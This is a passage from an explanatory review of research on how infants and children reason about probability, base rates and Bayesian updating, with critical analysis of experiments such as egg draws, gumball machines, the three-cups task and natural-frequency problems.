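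Vittorio Girotto and colleagues then gave preschoolers the kinds of choices that infants had passed. In *Young children do not succeed in choice tasks that imply evaluating chances* (2016), they report that three-, four- and five-year-olds all chose well when the task didn't involve chance, but only the five-year-olds did when it involved chance. The younger ones chose at random or followed superficial rules.

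If both results are right, children lose an ability between one and three and regain it by five. Placì, Fischer and Rakoczy (2020) tested both ages with the same procedure in *Do infants and preschoolers quantify probabilities based on proportions?* Instead of lollipops, they used plastic eggs on sticks. The blue eggs had cartoon eyes and contained a finger puppet, and the white ones were empty. One box held 9 blue eggs and 3 white, and the other 16 blue and 48 white. The experimenter covered the boxes and drew an egg from each with her eyes closed. In an otherwise identical control, one box held only blue eggs and the other only white, so the outcome was certain.

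| | Better draw, mixed boxes | Better draw, certain outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infants of 10 to 14 months | 17 of 34 (50%) | 18 of 31 (58%) |
| Children of 3 to 4½ years | 18 of 34 (53%) | 24 of 34 (71%) |

Neither group did better than chance with the mixed boxes. The infants' result isn't evidence against an early sense of probability, because they also failed the control. Babies who don't reach for a blue egg from a box of only blue eggs have some difficulty other than probability.

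Many of the infants may not have cared whether they got a blue egg. Before the test, each infant watched a blue egg go into one cup and a white egg into another, then chose a cup. The researchers kept only those who chose blue. Of the 62 infants who chose, 34 took the blue egg and 28 the white. These numbers would result if 6 infants wanted the blue egg and the other 56 picked at random, half of them blue. In that case, 28 of the 34 infants who stayed in the study would have had no preference. Even if all 34 understood chance perfectly, only the 6 would consistently choose the draw more likely to give a blue egg. The other 28 would split evenly, for a total of 20 out of 34, or 59 per cent. A study with such a sample could hardly detect an understanding of probability even if every infant had it.

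Unintended hints from parents may also explain the difference between the two infant studies. In the lollipop study, parents could see the jars and held their babies until the moment of choice. Placì and colleagues had parents wear opaque glasses, but because the infants failed the control, their study can't show whether hints had affected the earlier result. The difference between the two results also isn't statistically significant, with 18 of 24 babies choosing the better cup in the first of the 2014 lollipop experiments and 17 of 34 in Placì and colleagues' study.

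The preschoolers' failure is harder to dismiss, since 34 of 35 chose the blue egg beforehand and most of them passed the control, though ten of the 34 got it wrong. Placì and colleagues suggest that some children expected the experimenter to trick them. In one of Girotto and colleagues' experiments, a machine did the drawing. When the outcome was certain, 90 per cent of three-year-olds chose correctly, but when they had to compare proportions, they chose at random. This is the best evidence that confusion about the drawing doesn't fully explain the failure.

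### Guessing, or counting the blue ones?

A group can score 50 per cent without guessing. In the egg study, the worse box contained more blue eggs, 16 against 9. If half the preschoolers had gone by proportion and the other half by the number of blue eggs, 17 of the 34 would have chosen the better draw, and 18 did. One choice per child isn't enough to distinguish this mix of strategies from all 34 guessing.

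More trials can show which strategy a child is using if the experimenter varies the numbers so that each strategy produces a different pattern of choices. Suppose one urn holds 4 blue balls and 2 yellow, and the other holds 6 blue and 12 yellow. A child who wants blue and goes by proportion picks the first urn, while one who goes by the number of blue balls picks the second. If the first urn instead holds 9 blue and 3 yellow, and the second holds 2 of each, both children pick the first urn, but a child who avoids yellow balls picks the second.

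A newer experiment gave children aged three to five 18 similar trials. Children chose an urn, knowing they would get a reward if a ball of the target colour fell out of it after several mixings. Most five-year-olds consistently chose the urn with the higher proportion of target balls, and so did a smaller number of the younger children. In many of their choices, three- and four-year-olds seemed to use a shortcut instead, most often picking the urn with more target balls. The ability to choose by proportion therefore seems to be present in some children at three and in most at five, a more ordinary course of development than the group averages suggest.

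Some children older than five still judge chances by the number of winning objects. Boyer describes a task by Ruma Falk and Friedrich Wilkening in which one container held, for example, 2 blue beads and 3 yellow, and a second held 6 yellow. Children between six and thirteen had to add enough blue beads to the second container to make the chance of drawing blue equal in both. The correct answer is 4. A child who considers only the number of blue beads adds 2, and one who considers the difference between the colours adds 5, because the first container has one more yellow bead than blue. The youngest children tended to use a single number, those aged about eight to ten the difference, and the oldest the proportion.

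Counting could explain why a preschooler does worse than a baby. A four-year-old has recently learned that comparing numbers is a reliable way to find out who has more, and may do the same in a problem where it gives the wrong answer. But babies are sensitive to number too. Placì and colleagues note that infants of this age can tell apart quantities in a ratio of 2 to 3, the ratio of 16 preferred lollipops to 24.

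They also suggest that the babies might have passed by comparing numbers after all. The 24 preferred lollipops shared a jar with 96 others, so some must have been out of sight. If a baby could see all 16 preferred lollipops in the better jar but fewer than two thirds of the lollipops in the other jar, she would on average see more preferred lollipops in the better one. Great apes, capuchin monkeys and keas (a kind of parrot) pass similar tests, and Placì and colleagues think some of these animals may also have used the number of treats they could see. Their own boxes were wide enough to show all the eggs, which removes this shortcut. But the change of containers could itself have caused the infants' failure, as could the change of prize or the parents' glasses.

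### Gumballs that stay in view

Gualtieri and Denison suspected that preschoolers could do more than the method showed. They showed three- and four-year-olds two gumball machines on a tablet and asked which one gave the better chance of a blue gumball. A blue gumball earned a sticker. Unlike the boxes of eggs, the machines stayed in view while the child chose. The table gives the results for the 74 children in their harder experiment.

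| Blue in the better machine | Blue in the worse machine | Which machine had more blue gumballs | Chose the better machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 75% | The worse one | 88% |
| 100% | 60% | The worse one | 88% |
| 60% | 20% | Equal | 64% and 74% (two versions) |
| 75% | 25% | Equal | 76% and 84% (two versions) |
| 60% | 40% | The worse one | 73% |
| 75% | 40% | The worse one | 78% |

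All of these figures are above chance. The machines always produced the more probable colour, so children could have learned from the outcomes, and their choices did improve over the session. But 77 per cent of them chose correctly on the first trial, before they had seen any outcome.

Children who went by the number of blue gumballs would have chosen the wrong machine in four of the six comparisons in the table, so most of these preschoolers weren't doing that. But they may have used a cruder rule, choosing the machine that looked mostly blue. This rule would have worked whenever both machines held a mixture, because one was always mostly blue and the other mostly black. When both machines had the same majority, one of them had no black gumballs at all, so children were comparing a chance with a certainty. Gualtieri and Denison acknowledge that children still need a test with two mixtures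 that are both mostly blue or both mostly black, like the one that gave infants trouble.

The "mostly blue" rule would also have worked for the eggs, where the boxes were 75 and 25 per cent blue, but preschoolers failed that task. So even if they never compared proportions exactly, something about the egg task stopped them from using a rule they could apply to gumballs.

Gualtieri and Denison blame the instructions. In the infant studies, the experimenter says something like "Get the one you like!" A baby takes this as encouragement, but a four-year-old may realise that nobody can be sure of getting the one she likes, and wonder what the experimenter wants. In the egg study, children were also told to pick the one they wanted. Preschoolers passed the control with the same instructions, which is consistent with this explanation because one box in the control held only blue eggs. A child could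 be sure of getting what she wanted, so the instructions made sense.

This explanation is clever, but it can't account for all of the failures. Gualtieri and Denison connect this prompt with only one of Girotto and colleagues' three experiments, and younger preschoolers failed in all three.

Children may also fail because they forget the mixtures. In the egg study, the child chose between two cups after the experimenter had covered the boxes, so she had to remember each mixture and which cup went with it. The control doesn't rule this out either, because "all blue" and "all white" are easier to remember. In *From perception to inference*, Betsch, Lindow and colleagues (2021) argue more generally that a task is easier when the relevant facts are close together and there is little else to look at. In their earlier treasure hunt, animals with different records of accuracy predicted which house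 held the treasure. Each animal's record appeared at the edge of the board, away from the houses, and two thirds of nine- and ten-year-olds failed to give these records proper weight. In the gumball task, by contrast, the child points at the mixture she is judging.

A direct test would cover the gumball machines before the child chooses and change nothing else, as Gualtieri and Denison propose. But hidden samples can't be the whole explanation, because in the experiment with 18 trials, children chose an urn before anything came out of it, and many younger children still chose based on the number of target balls.

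### Imagining only one outcome

Brian Leahy and Susan Carey proposed a deeper limitation in 2020. They think many young children can imagine one way an event might turn out but can't keep two alternatives in mind at once, so they take the outcome they imagine for a fact.

The main evidence comes from the three-cups task, which Shilpa Mody and Carey published in 2016. An experimenter hides one prize under a single cup and another under one of a pair of cups, without showing the child which of the two. The child may open one cup and keep what's there. She should open the single cup, because it certainly holds a prize. Children of two and a half do this only half the time, compared with the third expected if they chose at random. We would expect this rate if each child imagines the second prize under a particular cup of the pair, believes it is there, and then picks between the two cups she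 thinks are full.

*Calculating probabilities from imagined possibilities* (Leahy, Vivanco and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of four-year-olds still choose this way. A similar proportion struggle with a task that uses a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. A marble dropped into the top can come out of either branch, so a child who wants to be sure of catching it should put a hand under each, but most three-year-olds cover only one.

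The proposal sounds like an explanation of the failures with eggs, but it predicts something different. Suppose a child imagines one draw from each box, picks the box that gave her a blue egg, and guesses if both draws gave the same colour. Let p be the proportion of blue in the better box and q the proportion in the worse one. She picks the better box with probability

p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + (p − q)/2

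With boxes that are 75 and 25 per cent blue, 75 per cent of children should choose the better draw. One imagined draw is a poor guide for a single child, but a group should still score well above chance if what children imagine follows the proportions in the box. Only 53 per cent of the preschoolers chose the better draw, but some were confused about the procedure. If 41 per cent followed it and the rest guessed, 71 per cent would choose correctly in the control, as they did, and the prediction for the mixed boxes would fall to 60 per cent. A sample of 34 children is too small to distinguish that from 53 per cent. In the version where a machine did the drawing, few children can have been confused, and three-year-olds still chose at random.

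In the gumball task, by contrast, children did better than predicted. If they imagined one draw from each machine, 60 per cent would choose the better machine when the two were 60 and 40 per cent blue, but 73 per cent chose it. When the machines were 100 and 75 per cent blue, the prediction was 63 per cent and the result was 88 per cent.

Leahy and colleagues suggest that infants may judge probabilities by the proportions in a collection they can see, while the ability to imagine an event several times and compare the outcomes develops later. This would explain how a baby can be surprised by a white ball from a red box while a four-year-old can leave one end of a tube uncovered. It doesn't explain why preschoolers fail with eggs, because they could see those proportions too.

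### Three cushions and a falling ball

Each trial of the three-cups task gives one bit of information, so it is hard to tell what a particular child is doing. In a 2025 study, Leahy and colleagues showed 31 four-year-olds and 40 adults a ball about to fall through obstacles into one of several bins. Before each drop, participants placed three cushions, and each cushion the ball hit earned a reward. When the ball could reach only one bin, children put all three cushions there on 76 per cent of trials. When two balls were sure to land in two different bins, they spread the cushions out on 66 per cent. Most of them therefore understood the game, but when one ball might land in any of two, three or four bins, they still put all three cushions in a single possible bin on 52 per cent of trials.

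Putting all three cushions on one side can be the best choice. If the ball has a 2/3 chance of landing on the left and a 1/3 chance of landing on the right, three cushions on the left earn 2 rewards on average, while two on the left and one on the right earn 5/3. Someone who knows the odds and wants the most rewards should therefore put all three on the left every time. A child who imagines only one outcome will also put them all on one side, but a third of the time she will choose the right. The researchers' model used this difference, along with each person's apparent taste for risk, to estimate how many outcomes that person had imagined.

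The model classed 16 of the 31 children as imagining one outcome, 3 as imagining a new one for each cushion, and 12 as imagining many. It classed 30 of the 40 adults as imagining many outcomes and only 3 as imagining one. The estimate for children is rough, with a plausible range of 30 to 64 per cent imagining one outcome, and the position of a pile is uninformative when the bins are equally likely. The classification is more convincing because it predicted behaviour in a different game, in which the same children had one cushion and two balls, one with a certain path and one that could go either way. Children classed as imagining one outcome put the cushion under the certain ball about half the time, as the proposal predicts. The odds of doing so were nearly three times as high for those classed as imagining many.

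When the researchers combined all the children's cushions, the spread across the bins was much like the adults'. As a group, the children seemed to know the probabilities, though half of them may have considered only one outcome each. The sampling hypothesis predicts this kind of match, and a child who can imagine several outcomes might still stop at one to save effort, because the first is the most informative. Leahy and colleagues propose asking children what will happen if the ball goes left, and then if it goes right. If a child answers both questions correctly and still piles up her cushions, she wasn't doing so merely to save effort.

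### Do children lack the idea or the plan?

To put a hand under each branch of the tube, a child must see that the marble could go either way and also think of using both hands. In *Three-year-olds’ ability to plan for mutually exclusive future possibilities*, Turan-Küçük and Kibbe (2024) tried to remove the need to come up with the plan by showing children videos of one adult who covered both openings and another who covered one. Both adults caught the marble every time. The experimenter then asked who would catch it "for sure" in the next game. In another experiment, children watched the same videos and then tried to catch the marble themselves. Three-year-olds did about as well as four-year-olds in both experiments, whereas earlier studies without videos had found a clear difference between the ages.

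This is good evidence that planning contributes to the difficulty. It is weaker evidence that three-year-olds consider both outcomes, because imagining one could be enough to choose the better adult. If a child imagines only that the marble comes out on the left, the two-handed adult will catch it, and the other adult will catch it only if her hand is on the left. If the child guesses whenever both adults seem to succeed, she will choose the two-handed adult about 75 per cent of the time. Turan-Küçük and Kibbe had assumed she would choose each adult about equally often.

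Other replies are similarly inconclusive. Turan-Küçük and Kibbe describe a study in which three-year-olds chose a machine containing only the gumball colour they wanted over one with two colours, but point out that the children might just have avoided the unwanted colour. *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world* reports that 14-month-olds can work out which of two objects is hidden by eliminating the other. The infants may have considered both possibilities from the start, or assumed one and switched when it turned out to be wrong.

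The most direct challenge came from a modified version of the four-cups task. In this task, one prize is hidden in each of two pairs of cups, and the child learns that one cup is empty, so the other cup in that pair must hold a prize. Shalini Gautam and colleagues reported in 2021 that children between two and a half and three did as well on the modified version as five-year-olds had in earlier studies. Leahy, Huemer and colleagues (2026), in *Do older 2-year-olds deploy explicit possibility concepts in action planning?*, repeated the experiment and got the same result. But when they made the same changes to the three-cups task, children did no better than before. Success with four cups also declined when children had more trials. Since both tasks require the child to tell a certain prize from a possible one, the changes probably hadn't revealed an understanding of that distinction that the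 original tasks had hidden.

### Naming the better machine and choosing the other

So far, the worry has been that children know more than they can say. Gualtieri, Attisano and Denison (2022), in *Young children’s use of probabilistic reliability and base-rates in decision-making*, found three-year-olds who did not use knowledge they could put into words. The children watched two machines try to pick up toys with a claw. One succeeded on five of six attempts and the other on one of six. When asked which machine was good at getting toys, 22 of 32 three-year-olds named the right one. The experimenter then told every child the right answer.

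Next, the children chose a machine to win them a toy alien. When both machines held only aliens, the reliable one was five times as likely to deliver one. Exactly half of the three-year-olds chose it, while four-year-olds chose it 81 per cent of the time. Even a child who imagined only one attempt by each machine would choose it 83 per cent of the time, more often than the three-year-olds did.

The three-year-olds did take the prize into account. When the reliable machine held no aliens and the unreliable one held only aliens, 78 per cent chose the unreliable one. Even younger children have succeeded at another form of the task. Waismeyer and colleagues (2015) showed two-year-olds an adult using two objects, one of which produced an effect more reliably than the other. The toddlers then chose to act on the more reliable object, even when both had produced the effect equally often. But they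 only had to copy an adult, while the three-year-olds had to compare the records of two machines and use them for a new purpose.

The three-year-olds may have been choosing by what was in the machines. This would have led them to the right machine when only one held aliens, but given them no reason to prefer either when both did. Older children's choices fit this explanation. When Gualtieri and colleagues gave four- to six-year-olds the same two machines with mixed contents, the children tended to choose the one with the higher proportion of aliens, however unreliable it was.

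Choosing the machine with the higher proportion of alien toys is sometimes correct. Suppose a reliable machine works five times in six and an unreliable one works one time in six. If aliens make up 10 per cent of the toys in the reliable machine and 90 per cent in the unreliable one, the chances of getting an alien are 8 per cent (5/6 × 0.1) and 15 per cent (1/6 × 0.9), so the unreliable machine is the better choice. If aliens make up 30 per cent of the toys in the reliable machine, its chance rises to 25 per cent and it becomes the better choice. A child who looks only at the contents will choose the unreliable machine in both cases. Most children still chose by the contents even when one machine never failed. The researchers call this base-rate overuse, the opposite of adults' well-known tendency to neglect base rates.

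## What happens when children are asked for the probability outright?

A child who calls a block a blicket or chooses a gumball machine doesn't have to say how probable anything is. To compare children fairly with adults, researchers would give them problems they must answer with a number.

### One problem in two formats

In *Children Can Solve Bayesian Problems*, Zhu and Gigerenzer (2006) asked schoolchildren in Beijing for probabilities outright. In one of their ten problems, a boy called Pingping visits a village where 10 per cent of people lie. The probability of having a red nose is 80 per cent for liars and 10 per cent for everyone else. Pingping meets someone with a red nose, and the children had to say how probable it was that this person would lie.

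The other version uses natural frequencies, which are counts that keep the size of each group. Ten of every 100 villagers lie. Eight of those 10 have red noses, and so do 9 of the other 90. Pingping meets a group of red-nosed villagers, and the child fills in "___ out of ___" to say how many of them will lie.

| Step | Percentages | Natural frequencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find how many don't lie | 100% − 10% = 90% | Already stated: 90 |
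| Find how many are red-nosed liars | 10% × 80% = 8% | Already stated: 8 |
| Find how many others have red noses | 90% × 10% = 9% | Already stated: 9 |
| Add up the red noses | 8% + 9% = 17% | 8 + 9 = 17 |
| Relate the liars to the total | 8 ÷ 17 = 47% | "8 out of 17" |

The two multiplications combine the prior with the likelihood, as Bayes's rule requires. The second version of the problem gives their results. The number of red-nosed liars is small partly because there are few liars, so the 8 already reflects the base rate. A child can skip the sentence saying that 10 in 100 people lie and still get the right answer.

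Counts don't help in this way when both groups are scaled to the same size. If a child were told that 80 of every 100 liars and 10 of every 100 honest people have red noses, the child would still have to multiply by the base rate.

The versions also differ in ways that have little to do with Bayes's rule. The probability version asks about a single person and the natural-frequency version about a group, and only the probability version requires division and an understanding of percentages. If children do better with natural frequencies, any of these differences could be part of the reason.

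### All or nothing in Beijing

Thirty children aged 9 to 12 tried the ten problems in percentages, and none solved any of them. Some added the percentages together and gave impossible answers such as 160 per cent. But their schools didn't teach percentages until the middle of sixth grade, and Zhu and Gigerenzer tested the sixth-graders before that. These children would probably have failed any problem with percentages in it, so their score of zero is poor evidence about their Bayesian reasoning.

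Other children did much better with natural frequencies. Across two studies, fourth-graders solved 19 per cent of the problems, fifth-graders 39 per cent and sixth-graders 53 per cent. Adult students solved 76 per cent in this format and about half when the problems were given in percentages. The researchers accepted only exact answers, so "9 out of 17" counted as wrong.

The averages describe very few of the children. In the larger study, 16 of the 30 sixth-graders solved at least seven of the ten problems, and the other 14 solved two or fewer. Among the fourth-graders, 18 of 30 solved none, while one solved all ten. The scores look as if each child either had or hadn't found a method. If children were gradually developing a better sense of chance, we would expect more of them to score in the middle.

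### Why didn't it work in Italy?

In *Children's quantitative Bayesian inferences from natural frequencies and number of chances*, Pighin, Girotto and Tentori (2017) gave Italian children five of the same problems in natural frequencies, and very few answered correctly. Gigerenzer, Multmeier and colleagues (2021) report in *Do Children Have Bayesian Intuitions?* that 75 per cent of the Italian fourth- to sixth-graders solved none of the problems, and that the Italian study's adults solved only 27 per cent.

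German children did nearly as well on these problems as Chinese children, although they do worse in international comparisons of mathematics. This counts against the suggestion that the Beijing results are explained by East Asian children being better at mathematics. Gigerenzer and colleagues tested 168 children in Osnabrück on eight slightly adapted problems from the Beijing set. Fifth-graders solved 38 per cent of the problems they had time to attempt, sixth-graders 45 per cent, and seventh-graders, whom the Beijing study hadn't included, 63 per cent.

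Gigerenzer and colleagues regard the Italian result as unexplained, but their own data suggest it may not be so unusual. They gave six other problems in natural frequencies to fourth-graders in Berlin, then repeated the study at another Berlin school. The median child solved two or three problems in the first study and none in the second. If results can vary this much within one city, a difference between Beijing and Italy doesn't have to be explained by nationality. The teaching, the children's reading or how the experimenter introduced the task might matter as much as nationality, though neither Berlin study was designed to find out.

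In a second experiment, Pighin and colleagues also tested whether the wording mattered by giving some children numbers of chances instead of numbers of people. In Pingping's village, for example, there would be 10 chances in 100 that a person lies, and in 8 of those 10 the person would also have a red nose. The children's accuracy depended on the type of question but not on whether the numbers referred to chances or people.

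This bears on a long dispute about why natural frequencies help. Gigerenzer argues that people and other animals have always learned about the world by counting cases, so the mind handles counts better than percentages. His opponents argue that counts help because they show which groups are parts of which, and that any numbers with this structure would work. Pighin, Tentori and Girotto (2017), in *Another chance for good reasoning*, took the second view after finding that many adults could solve problems about a single event when the numbers were chances.

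Brase and Hill (2015), in *Good fences make for good neighbors but bad science*, had already objected to an earlier version of this argument on the grounds that a reader may take "10 chances in 100" to mean 10 cases out of 100, which is a frequency. In one of Brase's experiments, adults who all read the same wording did better if they understood the chances as frequencies than if they understood them as probabilities. That supports Gigerenzer, but people who are better at such problems may also be more likely to think of cases.

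The dispute has limited bearing on children, because both sides expect them to do better when they can see the smaller groups inside the larger ones, and both have to explain why so few Italian children benefited. One proposal was to split the question in two, asking first how many people have red noses and then how many of those lie. Gigerenzer and colleagues tried this in Osnabrück, and it made no difference. Children solved an average of 3.8 problems out of eight with the split question and 3.7 without it.

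### Counting hats

Children who struggle with written numbers might do better with pictures, such as icon arrays, which show each case in a population as one symbol. Gigerenzer and colleagues used icon arrays in the Berlin studies with second graders (about seven and a half years old) and fourth graders (about nine and a half).

In one problem, 5 of every 20 students at Harry Potter's school have a magic wand. Four of these 5 also have a magic hat, as do 12 of the 15 students without a wand. If you meet a group of students with hats, how many of them have wands? The array shows all 20 students with their hats and wands, so a child can count the 16 students with hats, then the 4 of them who also have wands, and answer "4 out of 16".

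| Children | Problems solved with written natural frequencies | Problems solved with an icon array |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second-graders, both studies | 10% | 25% |
| Fourth-graders, both studies | 34% | 59% |
| Children with dyscalculia, separate study | 20% | 50% |

With the array, second-graders solved 22 per cent of the problems in the first study and 32 per cent in the second. Fourth-graders solved 61 and 54 per cent. The second-graders got 130 of their 750 answers right, far more than the 7 or so they would have got by combining the numbers in each problem at random.

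The experimenter first helped the children by reading out a similar problem and explaining the answer. Gigerenzer and colleagues reply that second-graders wouldn't otherwise have understood what to do. That is probably true, but a single worked example may be enough to teach a child which things to count. *Frequency Formats (2020)* found that German fourth-graders could solve some natural-frequency problems before any lessons on them, and that lessons with coloured cubes improved their results.

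Among 37 children with dyscalculia, a learning disorder that makes arithmetic difficult, those who saw arrays solved half the problems. Their teachers and therapists had expected them to solve none. The result was close to the 59 per cent for fourth-graders without the disorder, who were about the same age on average.

However, the comparison isn't quite fair, because the children with dyscalculia had help that the other fourth-graders didn't. Before answering, they had to circle in green every student with a hat, then cross out in red every student with both a hat and a wand. They did this correctly 77 per cent of the time. They could then count the red crosses to get the first number in the answer and the green circles to get the second.

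A better comparison is with the children with dyscalculia who read the numbers and had to mark a picture of 20 identical students. Only 30 per cent of their markings were correct, and they solved 20 per cent of the problems. Gigerenzer and colleagues conclude that written numerals are part of these children's difficulty. The results fit that conclusion, but a separate arithmetic test confirmed the diagnosis in only about half of the children.

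### Wrong answers with a method

Many of the wrong answers followed one of four rules that Gigerenzer and colleagues identified. The table illustrates each rule with the wand problem and shows the percentage of all answers that followed it in the second Berlin study, first with an array and then with written numbers alone.

| Answer | What the child has related | Second-graders | Fourth-graders |
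| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 out of 5 | Wand owners with hats, to all wand owners | 16%, 22% | 12%, 17% |
| 4 out of 12 | Hat owners with wands, to hat owners without | 11%, 7% | 5%, 8% |
| 5 out of 20 | Wand owners, to all students | 5%, 12% | 4%, 5% |
| 16 out of 20 | Hat owners, to all students | 4%, 4% | 2%, 7% |

A child who answers "4 out of 5" has confused the probability of a hat given a wand with the probability of a wand given a hat. This is a form of base-rate neglect, and adults make the same mistake. The other errors are less clear-cut. A child who answers "4 out of 12" has found the correct posterior odds, since the ratio of hat owners with wands to those without is 4 to 12. Her only mistake is writing the odds in a blank meant for a proportion.

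"5 out of 20" also gives the correct probability. Four fifths of the students have hats whether or not they have wands, so a hat is no evidence of a wand, and the probability stays at the base rate of 25 per cent. Both 4 out of 16 and 5 out of 20 equal 25 per cent, but the researchers accepted only the first. Few seven-year-olds who wrote "5 out of 20" can have reasoned this way. Still, the researchers would have marked the answer wrong even if a child had understood the problem and seen that she didn't need to count hats.

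Children in Beijing most often made a different mistake, counting all the liars instead of only the red-nosed ones, so that they answered Pingping's problem with "10 out of 17". Zhu and Gigerenzer counted 140 answers of this type across their problems, and five sixth-graders gave one on eight out of ten problems. Only 22 answers were of the "4 out of 5" type, about as many as random choices would produce.

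Zhu and Gigerenzer call this "pre-Bayes", because the child has found the right group and is close to the right answer. But two of the 10 liars don't have red noses, so they can't be among the 17 people who do. A child picturing the villagers should notice this. Children who made the mistake repeatedly were probably using the numbers without keeping track of which people each one referred to.

The Osnabrück study supports this interpretation. Children read about a package of cookies and judged six statements, such as that all the round cookies were salty. Within each grade, those who judged all six correctly solved 20 to 30 percentage points more of the probability problems than the others.

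### What does a correct count prove?

Gigerenzer and colleagues define a "Bayesian intuition" as finding the exact posterior probability without having learned probability theory. A child who answers "4 out of 16" meets this definition. But the same child could presumably say how many of the red bricks in a box are large, which we wouldn't normally call Bayesian reasoning. She has no earlier belief about wands to revise. She also doesn't have to work out which group to start with, because the question asks about students who have hats.

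When every case is equally likely, the posterior probability is the share of the cases matching the evidence in which the hypothesis is true. People who answer "4 out of 5" choose the wrong set of cases. A child who reliably chooses the 16 hat owners has still understood part of the idea behind Bayes's rule, and the results show that many nine-year-olds can do this.

She hasn't shown that she can weigh a prior against evidence, because the array has already combined them. One way to test this would be to describe a second village, where half the people lie but red noses are as common among liars, and among everyone else, as in the first, and ask in which village a red-nosed stranger is more likely to be a liar. In the second village, 40 of the 50 liars and 5 of the other 50 people would have red noses, so 40 of the 45 red-nosed people would be liars, compared with 8 of 17 in the first. If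 the experimenter asked before giving any of these counts, a child who could only count would have to guess. Neither Zhu and Gigerenzer nor Gigerenzer and colleagues asked this kind of question.

### A prediction instead of a number

Five-year-olds can use new evidence when nobody asks them for a number. In Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez's 2008 task with square and round chips, described earlier, five-year-olds guessed that a hidden chip was red, then switched to green when they heard it was square. The box of chips is much like an icon array, with one object for each possibility. A child who knows the chip is square can compare the three green squares with the one red square. To state the probability that it is green, she would also have to count all four squares and write "3 out of 4".

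The Berlin results suggest that this difference matters. Before asking for numbers, the experimenters asked whether more of the students with hats had wands or didn't. Second-graders answered questions like this correctly 78 per cent of the time, and 66 per cent of the time when the question was about one student with a hat. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 10 to 25 per cent who gave exact answers. But many children seem to have known which group was larger without being able to give both numbers.

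Schooling doesn't seem to be necessary either. According to *Basic understanding of posterior probability*, Maya adults who couldn't read and had no formal education revised their guesses about chips the way Western participants did. But when researchers gave pregnant women natural-frequency problems about prenatal tests, almost all the women failed. Many of them had at most a high-school education. Natural frequencies may mainly help people already used to written problems.

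Children's success with the chips also has limits. If the experimenter draws from the box repeatedly and asks for a prediction each time, young children tend to name the colour they didn't name last time. The task also doesn't test whether children weigh prior against evidence, because the two don't conflict.

### Eight nice robots and two naughty ones

The best-known conflict of this kind comes from a 1973 study by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Adults read a description of a man chosen at random from 70 lawyers and 30 engineers. He was conservative, liked puzzles and didn't care about social issues. Most people thought he was probably an engineer and paid little attention to how many lawyers and engineers there were. Kahneman and Tversky called this the representativeness heuristic, because people judge by how well the description represents the group.

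In some early studies, the youngest children relied on base rates more than older children and adults did. But the descriptions used stereotypes of people such as cheerleaders, and a six-year-old who has never heard of cheerleaders can use only the base rate. Gualtieri and Denison, in *The development of heuristics in children*, therefore used robots and taught children, for instance, that blue robots were nice most of the time and green ones were naughty most of the time.

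The researchers first tested each kind of information alone. Children saw eight robots of one type and two of another, then guessed the type of a robot hidden under a white coat. Four-year-olds chose the more common type 78 per cent of the time and five-year-olds 88 per cent. Three-year-olds managed this only when the types differed in colour. Other children heard how the hidden robot behaved but did not see a group of robots. Five-year-olds chose the type that matched the behaviour 94 per cent of the time and four-year-olds 69 per cent, while three-year-olds did no better than chance.

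Then 64 children received both kinds of information.

| Age | Chose the more common type when the description matched it | Chose the more common type when the description matched the other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 56% | 44% |
| 4 | 44% | 44% |
| 5 | 81% | 44% |
| 6 | 100% | 19% |

Three- and four-year-olds were guessing even when both clues agreed, so the combined task was probably too much for them. Gualtieri and Denison conclude that children respond as adults do by age six. However, each age group had only 16 children, and each child got only one problem of each kind. When the clues conflicted, 3 of the six-year-olds chose the more common type, compared with 7 children at each of the younger ages, but the effect of age wasn't statistically significant.

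It also isn't clear that the six-year-olds were wrong. With eight nice robots and two naughty ones, the prior odds are 4 to 1 that the hidden robot is nice. If each type behaves typically 90 per cent of the time, one naughty act is nine times as likely from a naughty robot, which makes the odds 9 to 4 that the robot is naughty. At 80 per cent, the odds are even. The description mentioned two acts, making a mess of the park and scaring other robots. If these count as separate evidence, 70 per cent is enough to favour the naughty type. The experimenter said only that each type behaves typically "most of the time", so a child who went by the description may have been following Bayes's rule.

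### Changing the numbers and the description

A better test of base-rate neglect is whether children change their answers when the base rate changes. Gualtieri and Denison (2020), in *Examining Developmental Change in Children's Information Use*, tested this with stories about schoolchildren. In one story, eight children in a class had made a craft and two had played baseball. The experimenter described another child who liked soccer and tag. Some participants heard only this, while others also heard that the child liked to run around at recess and ride a bike to school. In a second experiment, five children had done each activity.

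With equal groups, the base rate favours neither answer, so the choices show how much weight children give to the description. If the share of children choosing each answer matches its posterior probability, as the sampling hypothesis says, we can use Bayes's rule to predict their choices with groups of eight and two. When the groups were equal, 80 per cent of six-year-olds' choices followed the short description, which corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. If the description fits the group of two, the prior odds are 1 to 4, so the posterior odds are even and 50 per cent of choices should follow the description.

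| Age and description | Followed the description, equal groups | Bayesian prediction, 8 against 2 | Followed the description, 8 against 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4, short | 62% | 29% | 28% |
| 4, long | 60% | 27% | 30% |
| 6, short | 80% | 50% | 33% |
| 6, long | 87% | 63% | 70% |

The six-year-olds clearly used the base rate. The share who followed the same short description fell from 80 to 33 per cent when it matched the minority group. Counting an array can't show whether children weigh a description against the base rate in this way. The six-year-olds followed a longer description more often, even when it matched the minority group, as a Bayesian should if the extra details are informative.

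The four-year-olds match the predictions even more closely, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Each percentage comes from 20 children making two choices, and when the groups were equal, their preference for the description wasn't reliably different from guessing. Children who ignored the descriptions and chose in proportion to the base rate would score 50 per cent with equal groups and 20 per cent with unequal groups, fairly close to what these children did.

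Gualtieri and Denison suggest that younger preschoolers may overuse base rates, and that children become more sensitive to descriptions with age. They found a similar difference between four- and six-year-olds in a 2018 study. Part of this difference may come from learning what other people are like. A six-year-old who knows more children who love sports can learn more from hearing that someone likes soccer, so her likelihood ratio is higher. She could then choose against the base rate more often than a four-year-old without being any worse at using it.

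The source of the information matters too. *Exploring Information Use in Childrens Decision Making* (2023) describes a task for four- and five-year-olds in which a witness's report conflicts with the base rate. *Young Children’s Ability to Integrate Social and Numerical Information*, a University of Waterloo doctoral thesis, reports that children of these ages relied entirely on an accurate witness but also used the base rate when the witness was less accurate. Yet in the claw-machine experiments by Gualtieri and colleagues, children of similar ages relied on the toys inside and gave too little weight to each machine's reliability. A general tendency to neglect base rates, or to overuse them, can't explain both results.

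## Does meeting the cases, instead of reading about them, change the answer?

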